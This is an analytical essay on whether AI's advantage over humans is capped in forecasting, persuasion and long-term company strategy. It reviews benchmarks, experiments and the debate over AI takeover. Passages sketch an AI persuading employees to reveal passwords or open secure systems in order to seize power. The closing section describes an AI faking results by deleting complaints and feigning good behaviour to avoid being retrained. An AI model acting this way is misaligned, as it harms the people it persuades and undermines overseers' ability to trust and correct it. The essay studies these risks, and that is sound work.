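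Daniel Reeves argues that forecasting has a low ceiling. He co-wrote a 2010 study which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for American football and 6% for cinema takings, measured by the typical size of their errors. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sport is a special case, because leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. Sports markets beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, a website with questions mostly about world events, beat it by 0.13.

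Alexander then guesses how much better than people the best possible AI could be, using earlier advances as a guide. He imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. If AI's lead over the best people matched the lead of markets over simple models, the AI would on average give the event a 54% chance. If it matched the lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters, the figure would be 56%. An estimate based on chess is 62%.

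These leads are larger than they sound. A well-calibrated forecaster who averages 54% on the events that happen might give 64% on half of all the questions and 36% on the other half. That would improve the Brier score by 0.02, twice the bettor's lead. Alexander warns that his arithmetic is rough and was partly done by AI. His comparison with chess also assumes that the best human players are three pawns short of perfect play, yet Leela has beaten one of the world's strongest blitz players after giving up a rook, which is worth five pawns. He gives 70% odds that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

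### ForecastBench

Several earlier claims that AI had equalled human forecasters did not hold up well. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a test on past questions in which the AI beat the human crowd only after a statistical correction that the researchers did not apply to the crowd. The AI's search results may also have contained news published after the forecast date. Newer tests avoid this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet.

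The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such test, called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates the rest from databases on topics such as share prices and armed conflicts. The human standard is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have answered later sets, so the institute adjusts the scores for the difficulty of the questions.

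In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, uses one set of models to search for recent information and make forecasts, and another model to combine the results. If this system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 14% and 16%. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute wrote that the results were more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

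"Parity" here means that the test found no clear difference and was not sensitive enough to find a small one. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared each forecaster's Brier score on the market questions with that of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters beat the price by 0.017 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.035), and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040). Each interval is more than three times as wide as the lead that multiplied the bettor's money by 13.

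By August 2026, the outcomes of only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions were known. In the betting example, the gap between the two forecasters' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08, so the average gap over 57 questions would typically vary by chance by about 0.01, which is as large as the lead itself. Both sides would need to answer the same set of about 250 independent questions for the lead to be twice as large as the typical random variation.

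In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the Forecasting Research Institute compares constantly improving machines with people who forecast once, two years earlier, mostly alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. That finding matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was specifically about teams. However, a reader commenting on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) points out that a crowd's median forecast is usually more accurate than its members' forecasts, so comparing it with a single model favours the people.

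Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, test data retrieval more than judgement. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the company quotes a survey respondent who notes that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

### Forecasts that follow the market

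Another weakness of the market questions is that each comes with a recent market price, so a system can score well by repeating what other forecasters already think. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

ForecastBench converts its results to a scale on which always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Dominus calculated that in August 2026 anyone who copied the price given in the question would have earned about 70.9 points. Three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher. The superforecasters had 75.6 points and Cassi's system had 76.6.

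ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the market price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on the market questions, hardly better than a constant guess of 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, which is worse than they would have scored by copying the price unchanged. The human forecasters also saw market prices, but on average their forecasts were better than the prices.

In a stricter test, Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date. 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. That price was ten days newer than the one given in the question, so some of the 442 may have done as well as the price they saw. Cassi's system and the superforecasters clearly beat the due-date price only without the correction. Dominus argues that they can be treated separately because other people had singled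 them out before the analysis. A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it, since two good forecasters should often agree.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a June 2026 preprint from Vaticinus Research, claims that two years of larger models have not changed this pattern. Cassi's result is some evidence that the claim does not extend to specialised systems. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in April 2026 the superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on the market questions. The AI's score was then slightly below what the due-date price would have earned. By August the leading AI was about four points above that level. The superforecasters' score had fallen by almost five points, although their forecasts had not changed, because the scale depends on the difficulty of the whole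 pool of questions.

Copying matters to the argument about ceilings because a system that only repeats the market price cannot forecast better than the market. A system that improves on the price must have found something the traders missed or used their information better.

### Bots against professionals

In a Metaculus contest in the spring of 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions at the same time, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus then picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and compared their combined forecast with the professionals'.

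For a yes-or-no question, the comparison score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals, respectively, gave to what happened. Numeric questions use a related formula. The bots averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 on 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025 (−28.63 to −11.41). The probability they gave to the true outcome therefore went from roughly 18% below the professionals' to roughly 1% below it.

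This is strong evidence that the bots improved, but only weak evidence that the two sides are now equal. On the same scale, a forecaster who correctly gives a probability of 80% when the market estimate is 70% leads by about 2.6 points on average. The contest could have failed to detect a lead of that size for the professionals, or one almost as large for the bots. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Nine of the ten professionals also ranked above every individual bot, although Metaculus warns that luck affects individual rankings more than team comparisons.

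Good Judgment's July article cites Metaculus for the claim that professionals had led "by a large margin" in every contest. That claim fits the bots' earlier large defeats better than the spring result. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* suggests that newer models helped the bots catch up. The ten best-placed outside developers who answered a survey had all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in that series.

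### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal competition of about fifty questions, open to people and bots. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. According to Hindustan Times, a bot won it on 5 September, the first AI to do so. Other bots came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and about two thousand dollars on it.

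Events with a 15% chance happen fairly often, and when many bots compete, one may win by luck. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. The cup also gives the most points to forecasts that stay close to the truth for longest, which suits a program that can update them at any hour. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen compares such results to exhibition matches.

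The same forecaster gives a practical reason to think that AI is below its ceiling. Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for clues about the pope's travels, yet such bots cannot open some web pages that people read easily. A forecaster who misses a relevant page has not reached the limit of what anyone could know, but fixing this might improve the scores only slightly.

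AI's lead over human forecasters is clearer in cost and speed than in accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A bettor who can study hundreds of markets a week will find more mistaken prices than one who can study five, although Narayanan and Kapoor regard speed as unimportant for most tasks. People can buy the same forecasts, so an AI has little advantage over people with such tools unless its own system is better or they refuse to use theirs.

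The contests also leave out long-range and conditional forecasts, both of which matter for planning. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasts that look years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test. Conditional forecasts estimate what would happen if someone took a particular action. A planner needs them to choose between actions, even if it can correct its plan every day. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he consulted thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

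### How to tell a ceiling from a rising trend

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* describes this prediction as falsified or soon to be, but parity between AI and trained people is compatible with it. We would expect parity if both had reached a low limit on forecasting accuracy, but we would also see it for a short time if AI were overtaking people on the way to a much higher limit.

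| Later result | If people are near the ceiling | If the ceiling is much higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI's lead over strong human teams on the same questions | Stays near zero or settles at a small value while AI improves at other work | Grows from one year to the next |
| Average of several independent top forecasts | Hardly better than the best single forecast | Often clearly better than the best single forecast |
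| Accuracy at longer range | Stays about the same | Forecasts for a year ahead become as good as today's forecasts for a few months ahead |

None of these results would be conclusive alone. AI systems might level off because they learn from the same texts and make the same mistakes, just as two chess engines can draw without playing perfectly. AI's lead over market prices could also shrink because other AI systems are setting the prices. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI is already flooding the prediction markets. Top forecasters now use AI for research, which changes the human side of the comparison too. A fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would let human teams use simple tools but not copy an AI's forecast.

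The trend so far suggests that AI forecasting will keep improving, but AI has only just reached the level where a low ceiling would stop it. In February Metaculus (2026) projected that general-purpose models working from a standard prompt would pass its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. Alexander expects the evidence to be fairly clear within a year and decisive after two. If AI levels off slightly above the best human teams, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right that there is little room to improve on them, though even a small lead could earn a great deal of money in markets.

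The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early October. That round will replace the 2024 baseline, but it will measure the gap between people and machines at only one time. Good Judgment wants both to forecast over a longer period, with updates and questions from real decision-makers. Several such rounds, each with a few hundred shared questions, could show whether the gap is growing.

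## Persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at persuading others to act against their own interest. Persuasion matters because an AI that could talk people into almost anything would need few resources of its own, since it could use the money, passwords and authority of the people it persuaded.

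### Three sceptical arguments

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, as they do for forecasting, that irreducible error leaves little room to outperform trained people. The AI Futures Project agrees that there is a limit but sees no reason to place it at the human level. It argues that talent has a long tail, so a larger population usually contains someone better than the best person in a smaller one. It suggests that someone who knew only their own village would not have predicted anyone as persuasive as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

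Barak and Edelman argue that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of its bone, or a child out of a toy, has seen how little extra intelligence helps. One reader replied that a person is still much better at getting the bone than another dog, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. Barak and Edelman's example compares the person with a perfect persuader, but relative advantage depends on how well a rival persuader would do.

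Another reader pointed out that nobody, however clever, can talk a rock into anything. The limits of persuasion therefore depend partly on the listener's mind. Dogs understand food and tone of voice, but people also understand evidence, promises and threats, which give a persuader more ways to influence them. So the comparison with dogs may understate what intelligence can achieve with people.

The third argument, from AI Impacts, relies on chaos in the brain. A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing many sentences on the simulation and choosing the one that works best. But in the chaotic parts of the brain, a small error typically grows almost threefold in less than a second, so even the most accurate copy physics allows would soon behave differently from the original. If nobody can simulate a brain accurately enough, this kind of manipulation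 is impossible.

AI Impacts concedes that some brain activity is not chaotic, that people already predict one another fairly well by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and that an AI might discover better rules of thumb. It still finds it plausible that the ceiling on manipulation is fairly low. It proposes checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have managed, but had not done so when it published the argument in 2023.

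### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human expert in four experiments. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 295 human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or to an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

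The weakest human group were ordinary online workers. A second group came from the top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. All except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

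| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

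Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance. The last row compares them with AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use AI's average over three experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues used same-experiment comparisons throughout, AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

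Selection, practice, prizes and coaching thus took people from about 5 points to about 10. The typical spread between individuals within each group was only about 0.7 points, so these results give little support to the AI Futures Project's idea of a long tail of talent. AI averaged about 13 points, and none of the 318 estimates for individual people was higher than that. Someone who had seen only the human results might reasonably have put the ceiling at about 10.

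Many conversations failed to persuade, even though the average shift was 13 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. So about half of the opponents were not won over and, in Barak and Edelman's comparison, kept their bone, although considerably more would have done so against a champion debater.

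### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation of about ten minutes, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour.

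Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 11.6) and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0). The AI's effect was more than three times as large, a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). It persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. But the canvassers had to type, and their experience may help them more in person.

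The AI's instructions were to explain in concrete terms what an individual donation would achieve. The choice of facts seems to matter. Conversations packed with information are good at changing opinions, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work of their own in which such conversations did less to move people to political action. In the same work, how much a conversation changed people's opinions did not reliably indicate how much it changed their actions.

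### Speed and the number of claims

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In one version of the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its lead over the coached debaters then fell to an estimated 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims in the AI's conversations from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Nobody knows exactly why more claims help. Each claim might make the case slightly more persuasive, or a longer list might be more likely to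 include an argument that a particular listener cares about. Listeners might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Per word, the AI was about as persuasive as the best human debaters, and its lead came from writing faster and writing more. Persuading people by text thus seems to reward speed as chess does, although Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that few real-world mental tasks do. The lead might shrink in spoken conversation. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, while the debaters wrote about 34, and an AI that talked much faster than a person would be hard to follow. Rapport and reputation may also matter more face to face, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video added little to the effect of political messages.

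### How long the effects last

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions a second time, typically ten months after the conversation. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which may be no effect. AI's lead had fallen to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

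An AI that needed lasting loyalty would therefore have to keep talking to its supporters. It is not yet clear whether repeated conversations would strengthen the initial effect or only restore it. The fading of the effect matters much less when the AI needs only one decision. For example, if someone is persuaded to reveal a password, the persuader can use it before that person has second thoughts.

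### Acting against one's own interest

These experiments do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interest. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs money, but many donors are glad to have done it, and changing one's opinion about government policy is not an act against one's interest either. The experts also worked alone and had to type every message during the conversation, with copying and pasting disabled. A team with prepared answers could have made claims much faster, and the slowed-down AI's result suggests that this might have closed much of the gap.

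The prediction may therefore still be right, but the reasoning behind it is now much weaker. If chance mostly decided whether persuasion worked, and experts were already close to the limit, AI's effect should not have been more than one and a half times as large as the champion debaters'. A sceptic now needs a different reason for the prediction. For example, people may guard their own interests far more carefully than their opinions about policy. This is plausible, and it would limit both human and AI persuaders.

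An experiment with paid quiz takers comes closer to testing the prediction. Persuaders tried to steer them towards correct or incorrect answers to quiz and forecasting questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was more persuasive than people who were paid to succeed, both when it was truthful and when it was deceptive. Its persuasion changed how much the quiz takers earned. Those who believed its false arguments acted against their own interest by mistake, and it is harder to persuade someone who can see that an action will hurt them. In addition, the human persuaders were online workers, whereas the prediction concerns trained people.

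*AI is not normal technology* claims that events are already falsifying the prediction. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. It also cites suicides linked to chatbots and a man's attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after conversations with one. If the chatbots helped cause these acts, AI can sometimes contribute to extreme self-harm or violence. But the cases do not show that AI is better than people at manipulation, because they include no comparison with human manipulators and no count of similar conversations that ended safely. Fraudsters and cult leaders have long persuaded people to ruin themselves, so the upper limit on persuasion is well above zero, but nobody has measured how far it exceeds what the best human manipulators can do.

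### Influence without predicting individuals

The AI in these experiments did not need to simulate anyone's brain. In the opinion experiments, it was told to provide information, whoever the listener was. Chaos in the brain therefore does not prevent ordinary persuasion. AI Impacts accepts that someone can know how a group tends to respond without knowing what any member will do.

Suppose an organiser wants signatures from a town of 10,000 people and writes four versions of a letter. The versions would persuade 4%, 5%, 6% and 10% of readers to sign, but she doesn't know this. She proceeds as follows.

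1. She sends each version to 250 people chosen at random and expects about 10, 12, 15 and 25 signatures.
2. She sends the most successful version to the other 9,000 people. The 10% letter will come out ahead in more than nine trials out of ten, and it then brings in about 900 signatures.
3. She writes new versions of the winning letter and tests them the next time she needs signatures.

She gets about 960 signatures, compared with an average of 625 if she had sent everyone a version picked at random. She still can't predict which people will sign, and nine out of ten readers don't sign even her best letter. Like the magnet under the pinball board, her method uses feedback to make corrections, but it corrects only the letter, and each reader's response remains unpredictable.

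Advertisers and political campaigns have worked this way for decades, so an AI's advantage would come from writing more versions and holding a separate conversation with each reader. The gain from testing depends on how much the versions differ in persuasiveness. If the four letters had persuaded between 5% and 6% of readers, testing them would have added fewer than 50 signatures. Reach can matter more than quality, since a letter half as persuasive that reaches ten times as many people will collect five times as many signatures.

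The organiser also needs a response she can count, such as a signature or a purchase. Votes are secret, and no trial can show whether a particular general will obey an order next year. An AI that had to win over a few specific people in a crisis could practise only on people it judged to be similar.

### What gets in the way

In the experiments, each participant heard from only one persuader, whereas in elections and public disputes the other side replies. If both sides use equally good AI, much of its effect may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that build the models, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for. People could also send AI-written text as their own, which would remove most of a rival AI's advantage in writing, unless their AI was secretly working for the rival.

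The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* looks at the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half of the world's population could take part. It finds that other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie, generally mattered more than AI. Campaigns struggled to reach the people they wanted to persuade, and using AI to tailor messages to small groups had limited effect. The models of 2024 were weaker than those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so this record is a poor guide to how well current models can persuade someone who is already listening, but a better model does not make people listen.

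This problem did not arise in the experiments because participants were paid about £12 an hour and had agreed to take part. Outside a study, people can ignore a message or close the window, and many communication systems check who is sending it. People also tend to pay attention to those they already know, and messages from friends can be unusually effective. An AI that is a stranger lacks this advantage unless it can impersonate a friend or spend months becoming one.

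Distrust has been a weaker defence so far. Hackenburg and colleagues report that researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Their own participants could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. But a label is a mild warning, and the people in these studies had no reason to think that the persuader was their enemy. People who knew that an AI was trying to seize power might refuse to speak to it.

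Organisations can also make sure that persuading one person is not enough. Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of persuading any given employee to open a secure system, independently of the others. If any one of 200 employees can open it, the AI has about a 98% chance of persuading at least one. If the AI must persuade two particular managers, its chance falls to 1 in 2,500, but if any two employees can open the system together, its chance is still about 91%.

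Having employees report persuasion attempts helps more than such a loose rule does. Suppose the AI approaches the employees one at a time, and each one who refuses has a 5% chance of reporting the attempt. Even if a single employee can open the system, the AI has only about a 29% chance of succeeding before someone raises the alarm.

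## Running a company over many years

Talking someone into revealing a password takes minutes, but seizing power might require an AI to found companies, win elections in several countries and build secret laboratories, which would take years. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that superior intelligence helps much less with plans of this length than with shorter tasks. They ask readers to imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive who works with AI engineers and advisers, and another in which AI does every job, including the chief executive's.

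### The argument from long horizons

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design, a piece of software or a choice of shares to hold for a week. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until the company has followed it. For the sake of argument, they accept that an AI will far outperform today's people in many fields and may have long-term goals.

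1. The further ahead anyone looks, the more uncertainty remains. Companies and countries contain many people who are hard to predict and who react to one another, so beyond some point nobody can foresee the effects of a decision in detail.
2. Beyond that point, the most elaborate analysis does no better than a simple rule, which takes only limited skill to follow.
3. Superior reasoning therefore pays most at intermediate range, in work such as engineering.
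4. People can check the results of such work, so developers can build powerful AI tools for it that have no long-term goals.
5. People can use these tools themselves, so an AI with long-term goals would have no large advantage over them.

This argument is much better than the bare argument from ceilings because it compares two rivals. An AI may be a far better engineer than any person, but the human-led firm also has AI engineers, so that lead cancels out. The firms still differ in who sets the strategy. The second step of the argument does need a claim about headroom in strategy, and most of the dispute is about that claim.

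Barak and Edelman also distinguish an AI adviser from an AI chief executive. An adviser recommends a decision, such as selling at a loss, and explains how it would improve something people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that has no short explanation, just as a chess player may be able to justify giving up a queen only with a huge tree of moves and replies. The directors would have to trust the AI blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that directors would do so, and they think such elaborate strategies often fail because the world is unpredictable.

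They support the fourth step partly with an argument about training. Suppose developers reward an AI only at the end of a series of actions, and each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of attempts with 100 actions avoid every dead end, but only one in 23,000 attempts with 1,000 actions does. This makes it hard to train an AI directly on long-term results. Developers have since trained language models successfully on programming tasks with many steps, so the difficulty now lies more in how long it takes to get a result, which is hours for a programming task but much longer for a corporate strategy.

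### What the Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence helps less in long-range work. As evidence, they use data from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests, mostly at 18. A written test measured their reasoning on a scale from 1 to 9. Psychologists then interviewed those who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score on the same scale.

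| Occupation | Reasoning score | Standard deviations above the mean | Leadership score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
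| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 676 |

The heads of large firms score below doctors in cognitive ability, although they earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean.

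The same table contains evidence against this reading. The heads of large firms score higher than the heads of small ones, and members of parliament score higher than mayors. Larger organisations involve more people and probably longer plans, so if intelligence mattered less for long-term work, we would expect the scores to level off or fall. The comparison with doctors is also doubtful, because medical schools select applicants largely by school grades. Doctors' scores therefore reflect the requirements for entering medical school as well as those of the work.

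In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom had run companies. They estimated how much three traits mattered in determining who became a chief executive. Personality, as army psychologists judged it, had a weight of 58%, reasoning 31% and height 12%. The median head of a large company ranked above 83% of the population in reasoning, 92% in personality and 95% in the three traits combined.

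The average intelligence of executives cannot show that returns to intelligence diminish, because selecting people on several traits can produce a modest average in each trait even if returns never diminish. Suppose each extra standard deviation of intelligence always adds a quarter of a standard deviation to a person's quality as an executive, the rest of that quality comes from other, independent traits, and companies choose the top 0.1% by quality. The chosen executives will then average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the Swedish figure for large firms.

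This example also partly supports the sceptic. An AI with average human ability in everything except intelligence would have to be more than 13 standard deviations above the human mean in intelligence just to equal the chosen executives. But if it matched them in the other traits, any extra intelligence would put it ahead. Whether AI would outperform the executives therefore depends largely on whether it also has the other traits, and the persuasion experiments suggest that it may have at least one of them.

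Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay and the size of their firms both rose almost linearly with the three traits, with no sign of a plateau. However, the traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies receive, and even less of the differences in how executives ran their firms. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. So Barak and Edelman are right that measured intelligence is a small part of what makes a successful executive, but wrong that more of it eventually stops helping.

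### Beyond the human range

Doctors and the heads of large firms differ in reasoning by about a third of a standard deviation, or five IQ points, which is a narrow basis for predictions about minds far outside the human range. Barak and Edelman say more intelligent executives could in principle improve company performance, but they find this implausible given how much companies already pay executives. Their argument applies only to existing candidates, since no company has had the chance to hire someone ten standard deviations above the mean.

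In the discussion that followed the essay, the authors conceded that they could not rule out a sudden change at some much higher level of intelligence. They do not expect one, because any computer above a fairly low threshold of complexity can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. They think people passed a similar threshold with language. Since then, humanity's achievements have depended on pooling knowledge, so Newton surpassed Archimedes because he was born later, not because he was cleverer.

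The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that two machines able to compute the same things can still differ enormously in speed, and that nothing suggests evolution brought human brains close to the limit. Another reader pointed out that the historical argument relies on the past few thousand years, when knowledge and tools improved but brains stayed the same. That history is evidence that better tools help a great deal, but not of what better brains would do with them.

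AI Impacts disputes the second step of the argument. A rule that is easy to follow may still be very hard to find. For example, buying a small share of every large company is a simple strategy, but people had traded shares for more than three centuries before anyone offered the public a fund that did it. According to AI Impacts, each further unit of intelligence brings less benefit in chaotic systems, but the best possible performance may still require a lot of skill.

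The invented figures below illustrate this with two firms. They give the share of the variation in future results that each firm's forecasts explain.

| Range | Best possible forecast | Human-led firm | AI-led firm | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 95% | 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| One year | 40% | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Ten years | 5% | 1% | 4% | 3 points |

The forecasting lead is largest for medium-range forecasts, as Barak and Edelman expect, and small at ten years because nobody can forecast much that far ahead. But it is not zero, and a large company that makes hundreds of long-term decisions could profit from it.

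### Kosoy's objections and Barak's answers

Kosoy also argued that the essay misapplies chaos theory. A chaotic system settles into stable long-run averages if it stays within fixed bounds, as the weather does. Wealth and technology have no such bounds on the timescales that matter here, so a firm that gets ahead need not drift back to the average. Barak answered that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures best, and a chaotic part, which is noise in the long run. Complicated rules react more to noise, so he expects simple ones to win. Kosoy wanted a more rigorous argument before she would accept this. She added that a planner can start from slow processes, which are predictable for longer, and work backward to decide what to do now.

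The fall in battery prices supports both Kosoy and Barak. Someone who foresaw it in 2005 could have built a car company on that forecast without predicting sales in any single year. The forecast was useful for well over a decade, which supports Kosoy's view, but a simple trend line would have been enough to make it, which supports Barak's.

Kosoy and Barak also disagreed about leadership talent. Kosoy thought the essay denied the existence of business acumen and military genius. Barak replied that success depends on how well a leader fits the situation, and noted that Steve Jobs did far better at Apple than at NeXT, the computer company he founded between his two periods at Apple. Kosoy answered that mathematicians may also solve one famous problem and get nowhere with the next, yet nobody concludes that mathematical talent is unimportant. Luck and circumstances matter a lot in a contest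 between similarly able people, but less when the gap in ability is very large.

Barak's strongest answer was that most people would be suspicious of an AI leader, so it would have to be far better than a human before they accepted it. Another reader agreed that this distrust could give human-led firms an advantage even if AI leaders were equally competent. Kosoy replied that an AI could hide behind a paid human, and that many people would volunteer for the role if it made them rich. This would work for some purposes, but the AI would depend on someone who could expose it.

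### Whether people can rely on their tools

The human-led firm can compete only if its AI tools have no long-term goals of their own. Barak and Edelman argue that the tools would not acquire such goals without a reason. An AI trained to pass each programming test separately gains nothing by failing one test to make later ones easier. Barak and Edelman also point out that the language model GPT-3 could have made its own text more predictable by repeating "blah" endlessly. It didn't, because its training rewarded it for predicting each word of human writing, not for its total accuracy over a long text of its own.

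One reader described two ways long-term goals could still appear. In the first, an AI learns to fake good results, for example by deleting users' complaints. The developers discover this months later and train it to stop. That training may make the AI honest, or it may favour an AI that plans far enough ahead never to get caught. In the second, an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training and behaves well so that its developers will not change it. The reader guessed that the first problem had a 40% chance of becoming serious and the second a 25% chance.

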